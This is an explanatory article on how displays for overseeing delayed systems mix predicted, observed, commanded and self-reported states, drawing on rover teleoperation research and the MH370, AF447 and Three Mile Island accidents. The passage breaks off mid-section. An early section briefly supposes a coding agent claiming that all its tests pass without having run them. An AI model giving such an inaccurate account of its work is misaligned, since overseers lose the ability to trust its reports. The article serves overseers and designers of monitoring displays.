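# Predicted and observed states in displays for overseeing delayed AI systems

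## What the overseer of a delayed system can see

A delayed system is an automated machine or program whose reports reach the person in charge, the overseer, some time after the events they describe. Planetary rovers and deep-space probes are familiar examples. Others include a robotaxi that a remote operator monitors over a mobile network and a software agent that works on a programming job for hours and occasionally posts a progress note. The overseer watches the system and can approve what it proposes, redirect it or stop it, but must decide what it should do now using only reports of earlier events.

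Some interfaces, called predictive displays, show a rover or robot arm at the position calculated for the present moment rather than the one in the last report. This is useful, but no sensor has measured the machine at the calculated position, whereas an old report was correct when it was made, within the sensor's error. An overseer who mistakes the prediction for an observation may approve a move from a place the rover never reached.

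### Four kinds of state

One screen can hold four sorts of information about a system, often in the same typeface.

An *observed state* is what a sensor or an independent query recorded, together with the time of recording. If a courier scans a parcel at a depot at 09:12, the observed state is "in the depot at 09:12". The parcel may be on a van by noon, so "in the depot" without the time would be a guess about where it is now.

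A *predicted state* is what a model computes for a moment from which no observation has yet arrived. The model can be very simple. For example, a train app takes the last station the train passed, assumes the timetable speed and moves a dot along the line. The dot keeps moving even if the train has stopped in a tunnel.

A *commanded state* is what someone told the system to do or be, whether or not it complied. For example, a thermostat may be set to 21 °C while the room is at 16 °C because the boiler is broken.

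A *self-reported state* is what an AI agent says it has done or found. For example, a coding assistant finishes by saying that it has fixed the bug and all the tests pass, but it may or may not have run the tests. The overseer needs a record that the agent did not write for an observed state, such as the log of a test run she started herself.

Most of the trouble with predictive displays comes from showing what is largely a commanded state as a predicted one. A simple model does this because it starts from the last observed state and assumes that the system then carried out its commands. Its prediction is therefore wrong when the system could not comply, which is when the overseer most needs an accurate one.

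### Where the delay comes from

Part of the delay is the signal's travel time, which engineering cannot remove. *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum round trip between Earth and the Moon as 2.56 seconds. For Mars, *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, a post from the European Space Agency's Mars Express mission, gives a one-way time of about 4 to 24 minutes, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits.

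Computers add further delay because they have to encode, route, queue and decode the signal. On the Moon, this can take longer than the signal's travel. Cardinaels and colleagues give 6 to 10 seconds as the expected round trip for NASA's lunar rover VIPER, and signal travel accounts for well under half of that. In remote driving, nearly all the delay comes from processing. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024), who studied remote driving, note that communication delay changes with location, network congestion and even the weather. The car's perception software, its actuators (the parts that steer and brake) and the remote driver's reaction time add to the delay. Cardinaels and colleagues cite experiments in which a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make operators worse at their task.

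Infrequent reporting can leave an overseer with old information even when the link is fast. If a machine records its position every ten seconds, the newest reading can be almost ten seconds old before the next one is sent. For software agents, infrequent reporting usually adds more delay than the network does. An agent's messages may arrive in a few milliseconds, but if it posts a summary only when it finishes a stage, and a stage takes forty minutes, the overseer's information can be forty minutes old.

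An overseer may look at her screen only occasionally because she has eleven other vehicles to watch or has gone to lunch. Her knowledge can then be out of date even when the screen is as current as physically possible.

These delays should be kept apart because fixing one does not fix the others. A faster link does not help if the machine records too rarely, and neither a faster link nor more frequent recording helps an overseer who is looking elsewhere. An auditor who finds "latency: 80 ms" in a specification should ask which of these delays the figure covers, since it very likely covers only the network delay.

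### One-way delay, round trip and age

Spaceflight has the tidiest vocabulary for this, because its delays are too long to ignore. The *one-way delay* is the time a report or a command takes to travel between system and overseer, and the *round trip* is both ways together. NASA's *Reference Systems*, a chapter of the agency's introduction to spaceflight, ties them to the clock with two sums:

- time at which a command reaches the spacecraft = time of sending + one-way delay
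- time at which news of an event reaches Earth = time of the event + one-way delay

The round trip takes roughly twice the one-way delay, but not exactly twice, because Earth and the spacecraft both move while the signal travels.

When NASA's rover Curiosity landed on Mars, the one-way signal delay was 13 minutes and 48 seconds. ESA, whose Mars Express orbiter was overhead, explained that its controllers would learn of any problem with the orbiter more than 13 minutes after it happened. Even an immediate reply would take as long again to arrive, and an entire Curiosity landing could take place in the meantime. The controllers therefore loaded all the commands in advance and left the orbiter to operate on its own. ESA also gave the public the time when news of each event would reach Earth, because that was when it would know what had happened.

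The *age* of an observation is the time since the sensor recorded it. An observation arrives at age *d*, which is the one-way delay plus any processing time, and it continues to age on the screen until a newer one replaces it. If the sensor records every *T* seconds, the newest observation on the screen is always between *d* and *d* + *T* seconds old. If the overseer looks only once every *L* seconds, what she remembers can be up to *d* + *T* + *L* seconds old.

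A common mistake is to count a reading's age from when it arrived instead of when it was recorded. A reading from Mars could be correctly labeled "updated 2 seconds ago" when it is nearly fourteen minutes old. Ages can also be wrong because the remote system's clock is wrong. A spacecraft's clock is a counter that drifts, and NASA describes how engineers keep comparing it with standard time and publish a file of corrections. Without such corrections, every age on the display is off by the drift. The same is true for a car or a server whose clock nobody has checked.

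Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, illustrates how prediction can work better for one fact about a machine than for another. In *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (Strickland, 2025), project manager Suzy Dodd explains that when the probe is one light-day away, a "good morning" sent from Earth at 8 a.m. on Monday gets a reply at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday. NASA calculated that the probe crossed that distance on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. Its engineers used tracking measurements and the known trajectory, and they expected confirmation the next day.

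That prediction deserves considerable trust, since very little pushes a coasting probe off course. The state of its computers was harder to predict. Four days earlier, the mission team had noticed that they were no longer receiving science and engineering data, only the carrier signal, a radio tone with no data on it. IBTimes UK reports that engineers could infer from the tone that the antenna still pointed at Earth and the transmitter still worked. The tone was already a day old when it arrived. An accurate display for Voyager could have shown its position with confidence but would have had to leave much of its health blank.

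### Move and wait

In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between the two halves of a remote manipulator, a mechanical arm that copies the movements of a control in the operator's hand. Working without any prediction, most operators adopted the same method without prompting. They made a movement blind, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next one. Ferrell called this "move and wait". It was regular enough that he could predict how long a task would take under delay from measurements made without delay.

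Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, also tested delayed control, but with an arm that had six degrees of freedom, so it could reach and turn much as a human arm does. He delayed the picture by running one videotape through two recorders whose heads were 26.25 inches apart. At 7.5 inches a second, the picture reached the monitor 3.5 seconds late. Three students did 360 trials, half of them with the delay, in which they stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg.

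All three moved and waited, though nobody had told them to. Their tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay. The factor of ten is no constant of nature, as Black himself points out, and another delay would have given another factor. The more useful finding is that the time rose in a straight line with the number of waits, each of which cost slightly more than the delay itself. As a rough rule:

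time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × round trip)

A hypothetical job takes five seconds without delay and needs twelve waits. At Black's 3.5 seconds per wait, the waiting adds 42 seconds. At the round-trip signal time to Mars on the day Curiosity landed, it adds about five and a half hours.

More exact work requires more waits. Black's students crossed open space in a few large moves but needed many waits for the final alignment. In the plate task, a tighter hole slowed them markedly under the delay, though it made no clear difference without it. Because a television picture is flat, the students had judged depth without the delay by quickly jiggling the object around its target. This didn't work when each movement appeared 3.5 seconds later. Their hands also drifted while they waited, and breathing alone was enough to move the control.

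The sample was only three students, but the result agrees with Ferrell's. The habit has also lasted, and half a century later Cardinaels and colleagues describe move and wait as a common benchmark for new interfaces.

The method is slow, but the arm stands still during the wait. The state observed in a picture 3.5 seconds old is therefore still current, as long as nothing else disturbs the scene. This no longer holds when the system keeps going while the overseer waits, as a car in traffic does, or a software agent in the middle of editing files.

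Engineers have tried two ways to deal with the delay. One is to let the remote machine make some of the decisions. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a computer-controlled remote unit that could make limited decisions while people supervised it from home base. This is called supervisory control. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built such a system with three levels of automation and found that it had advantages both with a three-second delay and without one.

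The other option is to show the operator a prediction. Sheridan describes how this works for a robot arm in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*. The operator's commands go to the real arm and to a computer model of it at the same time. The model's arm appears immediately as a stick figure on top of the delayed video. The operator can see where the movement should end before the real picture arrives, is more confident in it, and makes several movements in a row before stopping to check. Each stop she skips avoids a full round-trip delay, which was the original argument for predictive displays.

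Sheridan thought that this kind of simulation suited only direct control and that supervisory control did not need it. He was surely right about steering, since a rover that avoids rocks by itself does not need a person on Earth to see each rock in time. But an overseer who has to approve the next leg of the drive, or order a stop, still has to estimate where the rover is now. The delay is as long as it is under direct control, and if the interface shows no prediction, she will make one in her head.

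### A rover in soft ground

Suppose an autonomous rover is driving in a straight line at 0.10 metres per second, the speed its overseer ordered. At time 0 it enters soft ground, its wheels begin to slip, and it slows to 0.08 metres per second. Nobody at the overseer's end knows about the soft ground.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed | 0.10 m/s |
| Actual speed from time 0 | 0.08 m/s |
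| Time between recorded positions | 10 s |
| One-way delay for reports | 60 s |
| One-way delay for commands | 60 s |

The positions come from a method that does not count wheel turns, because counting them would overstate the distance travelled when a wheel slips. The position recorded at time 0 reaches the overseer at 60 seconds and looks normal. The position from 10 seconds is the first to show any effect of the soft ground, and it arrives at 70 seconds. If the overseer notices at once and orders a stop, the order reaches the rover at 130 seconds. Throughout, the newest observation on her screen is between 60 and 70 seconds old.

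She could fall back on move and wait, driving the rover one metre at a time. A metre takes ten seconds on firm ground, but waiting for confirmation and for the next order to reach the rover would add 120 more, so it would average a thirteenth of its driving speed. If she lets it keep driving, its current position has to be computed. A display that calculates it from the commanded speed will show the rover too far ahead, and the error will grow by two centimetres every second.

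Anyone who builds or audits that display must answer three questions. The first is whether overseers mistake the drawn rover for one that a sensor has detected, and give orders accordingly. The second is how the display should change when a late position contradicts the drawing, and what happens to decisions the overseer has already made based on the drawing. The third is how she or the software can detect a divergence, meaning a gap between displayed and actual state large enough to change what she should do, when all the evidence about it is at least a minute old.

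## Accidents in which a display was taken for an observation

Official investigators have used logbooks and recorded phone calls to reconstruct two emergencies in which people mistook a calculated position for a measured one. In both, a screen on the ground still showed an airliner on its route after it had disappeared. A third accident, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, involved no prediction. A light there showed the command sent to a valve, and the operators took it to show what the valve had done.

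None of these displays caused the original failure. They affected how long people took to discover it.

### Flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. It went missing just after controllers in Kuala Lumpur handed it over to controllers in Ho Chi Minh City. Radar and satellite records later indicated that it had turned back across the Malay Peninsula and flown on to the southern Indian Ocean. The local times in this table come from the *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370.

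| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:19 | The crew sends its last radio message |
| 01:39 | Ho Chi Minh City tells Kuala Lumpur that it has no radio contact and has lost the aircraft on radar |
| 01:57 | Ho Chi Minh City reports that nobody has answered its calls on many frequencies or its calls through other aircraft |
| 02:03 | Kuala Lumpur passes on word from the airline that the aircraft is in Cambodian airspace |
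| 02:07 | Ho Chi Minh City replies that controllers in Phnom Penh know nothing about the flight |
| 02:15 | The airline tells the Kuala Lumpur supervisor that the aircraft can exchange signals with its flight tracker |
| 02:18 | Ho Chi Minh City confirms that the planned route does not cross Cambodia |
| 02:33 | The airline says that the aircraft is still sending movement messages, and gives coordinates east of Vietnam |
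| 03:30 | The airline tells Kuala Lumpur that the tracker shows projected positions and is unreliable |
| 05:30 | The supervisor activates the rescue coordination centre |
| 06:32 | The rescue centre sends out a distress message |

The airline's operations centre was reading the positions from Flight Explorer, a program that uses an aircraft's flight plan to calculate where the aircraft should be and updates the position every 30 minutes. According to an airline statement covered in Malaysiakini's *MAS blames software for 'MH370 in Cambodia' gaffe* (2014), the program raised no alarm when something was wrong. It kept drawing the predicted flight until the pilots reported otherwise.

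The program calculated that the aircraft was in Vietnamese airspace. But when the user zoomed in, the map label for Vietnam disappeared while the word "Cambodia" stayed on the screen, and the staff thought the program placed the aircraft over Cambodia. They also mistook the predicted position for an observed one. At about 02:15, the aircraft was actually over the Strait of Malacca, on the other side of the peninsula.

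The employee in charge of the tracker that night told the Malaysian investigation team, "I did not notice that the position was actually projected movement and not actual." He could not explain clearly how the system worked, which he blamed on a lack of training. When the investigators asked for the user manual, there was none in the office.

The information sounded more certain each time someone passed it on. The airline later said that the "signals" the aircraft was reported to be exchanging at 02:15 were only its expected location on the tracker. At 02:37 Kuala Lumpur told Ho Chi Minh City that the aircraft was still flying and was sending position reports to the airline, though there were no such reports. The message included coordinates for 02:33, given to five decimal places, which implies a precision of about a metre. A controller who heard them over the phone had little reason to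 suspect that they were an estimate.

The best evidence that the display changed what somebody did comes from the supervisor in Kuala Lumpur. He was in the rest area when a junior controller told him about the missing flight at around 02:00. He phoned the airline and heard that the aircraft was in Cambodian airspace. He told the investigators that he took no further action because he was satisfied the aircraft was still flying. He wrote in his logbook that the centre had based its response on information from Ho Chi Minh City and the airline's flight tracker.

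There was plenty of evidence against the tracker's position. Ho Chi Minh City, Phnom Penh and the other aircraft in the area had all failed to find or reach the flight, and its planned route did not enter Cambodia. But most of this evidence was a lack of contact, which can have a harmless explanation such as a broken radio, while the tracker showed a definite place on a map.

Malaysiakini, citing the timeline in the preliminary official report, says the airline took 95 minutes to warn controllers that its positions were projections. The chronology in the final report gives a slightly shorter time. The warning came at 03:30, 86 minutes after Kuala Lumpur passed on the Cambodian position at 02:03. The airline must have supplied that position a little earlier, but probably not before 01:58, when the controller was still saying he would try to call the airline. The delay was therefore about 91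 minutes at most.

The Malaysian investigation team does not estimate how much delay the tracker caused, saying only that the information did not help and further complicated the situation. The team's deadlines allow a rough estimate, however. In the team's view, Kuala Lumpur should have declared a distress phase at 02:27, so the message sent at 06:32 was 245 minutes late. The false position went uncorrected for the first 63 minutes, about a quarter of that delay, until the airline withdrew it.

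This probably understates the tracker's effect, because correcting the position did not undo what people had already done based on it. The supervisor had gone back to the rest area at around 02:30. The airline gave its correction to a radar controller at 03:30, half an hour after the night shift's changeover, and the supervisor stayed in the rest area for another two hours. The controller did not say he would wake his supervisor until 05:20, when an airline captain told him that the aircraft seemed never to have left Malaysian airspace.

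But other failures had nothing to do with the tracker. Ho Chi Minh City should have reported the missing radio contact by 01:27 but did so 12 minutes late. The radar controller in Kuala Lumpur was busy with four other flights and did not see MH370's symbol vanish. He also missed an unidentified aircraft heading for the Malaysian coast, which was visible on his screen for more than 12 minutes in total, and he failed to alert other radar units, civil or military. An assistant was working as planning controller without training for the role. After the supervisor finally activated the rescue centre, staff took another 62 minutes to send the distress message.

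The radar screen itself briefly showed a prediction. When the supervisor replayed the recording, he saw that the aircraft's label had begun to "coast" four or five miles past the handover point, meaning that the system kept moving the label after the radar had stopped detecting the aircraft. Controllers are familiar with coasting, and it would have been a useful warning, but nobody was watching that part of the screen.

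### Flight AF447

Air France flight AF447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic at 02:14:28 UTC on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked its airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, lists no failure of air traffic control among the causes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The display in question was in a control room in Dakar, Senegal, and is relevant only to the aftermath, when about six hours passed before anyone sent an alert message.

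The aircraft was due to pass from Brazilian to Senegalese control at 02:20, at a point over the ocean called TASIL. There is no radar coverage there, so controllers rely on the crew's radio reports or on a data link called ADS-C, through which an aircraft regularly reports its position. Dakar was trying out a new traffic management system, Eurocat, that could use ADS-C reports. At 01:33 and 01:35, the system rejected a data connection with AF447 because it held no flight plan for the aircraft.

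At 01:46 the Dakar controller asked his Brazilian colleague for the missing details. Dakar then created and activated a flight plan, from which Eurocat generated and displayed what the BEA calls a virtual flight, following the planned route through Dakar's airspace. At 02:01, Eurocat rejected a third connection because the new plan lacked the aircraft's complete registration, so the real aircraft could not report its position.

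The virtual flight was due to enter Dakar's airspace at 02:20, nearly six minutes after the real aircraft had hit the water. A picture of the Dakar screen at 03:41 shows AF447 as a green square. The square meant that the system had a flight plan, and green meant that a controller had accepted responsibility for the flight. Another Air France flight, AF459, appears as a solid blue triangle. The triangle meant that the aircraft had logged on to the data link, and the solid fill meant that it was transmitting its position. Anyone who knew the code could have seen that no position reports were coming from AF447. But the BEA found that not all the controllers on duty had been trained on Eurocat, that they had no user guidelines, and that they understood its specifics poorly.

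Accepting a flight also switched on Eurocat's monitoring alarms. One would sound if the aircraft left its assigned altitude, another if it strayed sideways from its route, and a third if reported times differed from estimated ones. None of these could help here, because a virtual flight follows its plan exactly and the aircraft was sending no reported times to compare with the estimates.

Dakar gave the flight's estimated times to the next control centre, on the island of Sal in Cape Verde, and the two centres went on discussing them for hours:

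- At 02:47 the Dakar controller said that AF447 would leave his airspace at 03:45. A minute later, he added that the crew had not yet contacted him.
- At 03:54 the Sal controller rang to check the time. Dakar confirmed 03:45, and Sal suggested that the aircraft was probably running late.
- At 04:07 Dakar confirmed 03:45 again, and the Sal controller pointed out that it was already 04:08. He had AF459 on his radar, although it was due after AF447. He thought AF447 might now arrive at 04:29 or 04:30.
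- At 05:10 a Brazilian controller told Sal that, by his own calculations, the flight should arrive at 05:11.

Each time AF447 failed to appear, someone revised its expected arrival time. This would have been sensible if the aircraft had been late, but it meant that its absence never counted as evidence that it was no longer flying. The strongest such evidence available at Sal was the arrival of AF459, which the controller there used to revise the estimate for AF447.

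People discovered the error gradually as they compared information. At 04:21 Dakar asked Brazil to confirm that the aircraft had passed TASIL at 02:20, and learned that this time was only an estimate. Air France had different evidence. The aircraft had automatically sent fault messages to the airline's maintenance centre, and by 04:59 the airline had found that all its text messages to the cockpit were coming back undelivered. The Brazilian rescue centre registered the disappearance at 05:23. A control centre in Madrid sent the first alert message at 08:22, and the first search aircraft took off at 11:04.

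The BEA concludes that Dakar's use of a system still under trial encouraged a representation of AF447 "with no connection with its real position", and that this distanced the controller from monitoring his traffic. It does not estimate how much the virtual flight contributed to the delay. About half of the six hours between the missed contact at TASIL and the first alert message had passed by 05:23. The virtual flight can hardly explain the second half, when a rescue centre already knew that the aircraft was missing and was gathering information about it.

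In the first half, the BEA gives at least as much attention to two other causes. Radio contact over that part of the ocean failed so often that controllers treated silence as normal. Each centre also waited to hear from another. The Brazilian controller expected Dakar to call if the flight did not make contact within three minutes of its expected arrival. The Dakar controller was waiting for Sal to tell him that the flight had reached its airspace.

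### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), equipment faults started the accident and human errors made it much worse.

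An indicator light in the control room showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had moved. The operators relied on the light and believed the valve had closed, and they did not heed other indications that it was open. The leak went on for more than two hours.

The reactor's emergency cooling came on automatically. But the operators had learned to keep the water at a specified level in one tank, the pressurizer, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was then without water for long periods. The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

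The control room made it hard to discover the mistake. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The printer that recorded the alarms jammed at one point and fell more than an hour behind events. Although the operators were beside the machine they controlled, the printed alarms reached them after a longer delay than any radio signal from Mars. The supervisors who later took charge were also slow to recognise the damage to the core.

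The light at Three Mile Island showed the valve's commanded state, and the operators assumed that the valve had closed as commanded. Flight Explorer and Eurocat relied on a similar assumption, that the aircraft was following its flight plan, but in their case the assumption was built into the software, which calculated a position from it.

One can check such a display by asking what it would have shown if things had gone wrong. In the case of the valve, it would have shown exactly the same thing, because the signal went out either way. Likewise, with no word from the pilots, Flight Explorer would have drawn the same position whether MH370 was flying on, had turned back or had crashed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the consequence precise:

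odds of trouble after looking = odds of trouble before looking × (probability of this display if there is trouble ÷ probability of this display if there is none)

For both displays the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose the supervisor in Kuala Lumpur had put the chance of an emergency at one in four before he rang the airline. The tracker gave him no reason to lower that estimate. He should have stayed as worried as before and become more worried with each further unanswered call, but he went back to the rest area.

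The same calculation explains why such a display can seem trustworthy for years. Nearly every day, the valve closes when it should and the aircraft follows its plan, so the display is right. Its users come to trust it without learning whether it would show a failure.

A sensor on the valve could have shown its position almost at once, so delay did not cause the false belief about it. An aircraft in mid-ocean with no working link could not be observed, so its display could show only a prediction or a blank. Showing a commanded state as an observed one is therefore a less excusable design error than showing a predicted state as an observed one, though both mislead people in the same way.

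The President's Commission does not say how much the light contributed to the damage, but it does find that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Their false belief about the valve kept the leak going, but the reactor was wrecked only because they also misread the pressurizer. That second mistake did not involve a commanded or predicted state.

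Other investigations had called operator error the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the errors were decisive but blamed them on poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on earlier warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. There too the water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The plant was running at 9 percent power, and after about 20 minutes the operators stopped the leak by shutting a second valve. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer urged in a memorandum that operators get clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

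### Would it have happened without the display?

Nobody can rerun an accident without the display, so the closest comparison is the Brazilian control centre that handled AF447, which had no virtual flight on a screen. Its controller worked from a flight progress strip, a written record of the flight with its expected times, and Brazil also raised no alarm before 05:23. Removing the green square from the screen in Dakar might therefore have made little difference.

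Predictions may still have done harm. The Brazilian strip also held estimated times, and the controllers treated the estimate for TASIL as a reason to think that the aircraft had moved on. The comparison weakens the case against Eurocat's picture much more than it weakens the general claim that people are slower to notice a missing aircraft when they have a predicted position to refer to.

The claim is stronger for MH370 because the supervisor explained his own decision. He said he took no further action because what the airline had told him led him to believe the aircraft was flying. He gave this account after the event and had a reason to share the blame, but the recorded calls and the logbook are consistent with it.

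We also cannot tell from these accidents how often people make this mistake, because we know only about cases that ended badly. The airline's tracker was presumably about right on most nights, and nobody investigated the nights when a controller asked about a position and correctly treated the answer as a guess. We need controlled experiments to find out how often people are fooled and which labels or symbols would help.

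None of the accidents involved an AI agent. The argument from Bayes' rule still applies to agents, because it depends only on how the display gets its contents. If a progress bar for a software agent advances with the planned steps, without any check of the results, it will look the same whether the work has succeeded or failed. But unlike an aircraft or a valve, an agent can write an account of what it has done, and the accidents offer no evidence about such self-reported states.

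The overseer of an agent is also worse off in one respect. Ho Chi Minh City called Kuala Lumpur four times in the first half-hour about a flight it could not find, and Sal kept asking Dakar where AF447 was. The callers had their own radios and radar, so they did not depend on the mistaken display. Someone who watches a software agent alone may have no such colleague who will call to ask why the work has not arrived.

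## Predicting the present state and bounding the error

Flight Explorer and Eurocat kept calculating positions from a flight plan when no reports arrived. A better method starts from the last observed state and adds what the system has probably done since. This prediction becomes less accurate as the observation ages, so the display's designer must also work out how large the error can be.

### From the last value to a motion model

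The simplest method, holding the last value, shows the last recorded position until a newer one arrives. This amounts to predicting that nothing has moved. It works for a robot arm whose operator moves it and then waits. But the rover in soft ground keeps driving at 0.08 metres per second, so after 60 seconds it is 4.8 metres ahead of the held position.

Extrapolation at constant velocity needs one more observation. Two recorded positions give a velocity, and the display assumes that it has not changed since:

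predicted position = last position + velocity × age of the last position

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments*, predict the current positions of obstacles around a robot arm, because the software takes time to process the camera's images. The software compares the nearest obstacle point in successive frames to estimate a velocity, then shifts all the obstacle points accordingly. To limit errors, it keeps the previous velocity if the nearest point jumps too far between frames, and it caps how far ahead it predicts and how far it shifts a point. It also never moves a point past the tip of the arm, because the arm would then dodge towards the real obstacle.

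Such precautions make sense because extrapolation magnifies measurement errors. Suppose each recorded position of the rover has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 centimetres. If the display extrapolates from two positions recorded ten seconds apart, the error grows to 46 centimetres at 60 seconds ahead and 88 centimetres at 120 seconds. Averaging over more positions reduces the error, but the display then takes longer to show that the rover has slowed down.

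Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs* (unmanned ground vehicles), add a correction to a predictor that advances each quantity at its last reported rate of change. The predictor compares each late report with its own prediction for the same moment and feeds back part of the difference, the residual. Stronger feedback corrects faster but overshoots more, and too much makes the prediction unstable. With a longer delay, less feedback is enough to cause instability. The researchers therefore compensated for only 0.3 seconds of the 0.6-second delay.

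Nineteen people drove a simulated military truck with this predictor and a round-trip delay of 0.9 seconds. When the delay was constant, the predictor eliminated 15 percent of the time that the delay had added on the track. It eliminated 47 percent when the designers averaged the extrapolated heading with one calculated from the driver's steering commands. The predictor would probably save less time in a real vehicle, since the simulation supplied the exact delay and could draw a perfect view from any position.

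Calculating a heading from steering commands is a simple case of a motion model, which works out how the system should have moved in response to its commands. Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation*, used one to drive a real electric car over a 4G mobile network. Each video frame arrives with the car's speed and acceleration, and the control station keeps a list of the steering angles that the driver has sent. The computer runs through that list in steps of about 20 milliseconds:

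- radius of the turn = distance between the axles ÷ tan(steering angle)
- change of heading = speed × length of the step ÷ radius
- change of position = the corresponding movement along an arc of that radius

For a rover with orders to drive straight ahead at 0.10 metres per second, the motion model adds 0.10 metres per second times the age of the last position to that position. Extrapolation gives the same answer on firm ground and a better one on soft ground. By 70 seconds the overseer has two positions from the soft ground, so extrapolation uses the correct speed of 0.08, while the motion model still uses 0.10.

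The motion model does better than extrapolation after a new command. It can stop the drawn rover when a stop order should take effect, whereas extrapolation keeps it moving until the reports show that it has stopped. This is a good reason to combine the two methods, but the calculations below use only the commanded speed, as a simple display would.

### The state now and the state when a command arrives

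Predicting where the rover is now is different from predicting where it will be when an order reaches it. The newest position on the overseer's screen is 60 to 70 seconds old, and it will be 120 to 130 seconds old when an order sent now arrives.

| Quantity | Now | When an order sent now arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the last recorded position | 60–70 s | 120–130 s |
| Predicted distance beyond it, at 0.10 m/s | 6.0–7.0 m | 12.0–13.0 m |
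| Actual distance beyond it, at 0.08 m/s | 4.8–5.6 m | 9.6–10.4 m |
| Error | 1.2–1.4 m | 2.4–2.6 m |

Suppose the overseer wants the rover to turn into a gap between two rocks, 12 metres beyond the position she has just received. If the ground were firm, she would have to send the order immediately. A display of the present would show the rover only halfway to the gap, so she might think she had a minute to decide. On the soft ground, an order sent immediately would make the rover turn 2.4 metres too early.

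Designers use the name "predictive display" for displays that predict two different moments. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, aim to show the current view. Prakash and colleagues aim to show what the car will see when the driver's command arrives. At 4 metres per second and a round trip of 0.4 seconds, the car will then be 1.6 metres ahead of where the camera recorded the frame. Prakash and colleagues criticise an earlier display, which drew the path the car would take in an emergency stop, because it left out the delay of the driving commands. An auditor should ask which moment a display shows, because an overseer cannot tell from the picture.

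The two predictions also depend on different commands. The rover's current position depends only on commands that the overseer sent at least 60 seconds ago, because later ones haven't reached it yet. Its position when a new command arrives depends on all the commands she has sent so far.

Suppose the operator ordered a stop 30 seconds ago, the ground is firm and the newest position is 60 seconds old. The rover is now 6 metres beyond that position and still driving. It will stop at 9 metres, and it will be standing there when a new order arrives. A display that applied the stop as soon as she sent it would show the rover stopped at 3 metres.

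Predicting the state at command arrival is harder when the command delay varies, because the next command's travel time is unknown. Prakash and colleagues estimate the delay that 95 percent of commands will not exceed and use it in the prediction. The car holds any command that arrives earlier until that much time has passed. If commands usually take 30 milliseconds and the estimate is 60, the car holds a typical command for another 30. This makes the delay slightly longer but steadier. If the car receives nothing for 200 milliseconds, it makes an emergency stop.

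The calculation leaves out the driver's reaction time because a driver inside the car has one too. That is reasonable for steering, but an overseer who studies a map before approving a route may need 20 seconds, during which the rover moves another 2 metres at the commanded speed.

In road tests, a remote driver followed a marked line around a bend at 10 km/h. The typical deviation was about 0.53 metres with the ordinary delayed video, 0.4 metres with the predicted view, and 0.2 metres when someone drove from inside the car. The improvement from prediction is encouraging, particularly since prediction added about 30 milliseconds of delay, but each condition had only one remote driver and two laps.

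### The Smith predictor

These displays have an ancestor in control theory, a method that O. J. Smith introduced in 1957. An automatic controller that reacts to late measurements may overcorrect, so Smith's method gives it a corrected value instead. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, writes it as:

corrected value = y − yₙ + y₀

Here y is the newest measurement, yₙ is the model's value for the same moment, and y₀ is the model's value without the delay. If the model is accurate, y and yₙ cancel and the controller receives y₀. Otherwise, their difference adjusts y₀ by the last known error.

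In the rover example, the model predicts that the rover starts at time 0 and drives at 0.10 metres per second. At 70 seconds, the rover's position from 10 seconds arrives. It is 0.8 metres, but the model predicted 1.0. The model's prediction for 70 seconds is 7.0 metres, so the corrected value is 0.8 − 1.0 + 7.0 = 6.8 metres. This equals the last received position plus 0.10 metres per second times its age of 60 seconds. The correction accounts for how far the rover had fallen behind the prediction by 10 seconds but not for how much further it has fallen behind since, and its actual position is 5.6 metres.

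For remote driving, Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle Teleoperation*, use a version in which yₙ lags by the whole round trip. The value y₀ then shows how the car would move if each steering command took effect immediately. The real car responds one command delay later, so the displayed car is always ahead of it by that delay, showing the predicted state when the current command arrives. Prakash and colleagues say this gives the operator a sense of controlling the car in real time. An operator could easily mistake the displayed position for the car's present one.

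Any mismatch between the model and the real system, in behaviour or delay, adds an error to the corrected value. The error matters more when a person or controller steers by that value than when someone only watches it, because each error affects the next command. Wafi shows that a small enough error in the assumed delay cannot make the loop unstable, given a stable system, a linear controller and a correct motion model. The faster the controller reacts, the smaller the error must be.

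### How far off the prediction can be

The error of the simple rover display follows from one formula:

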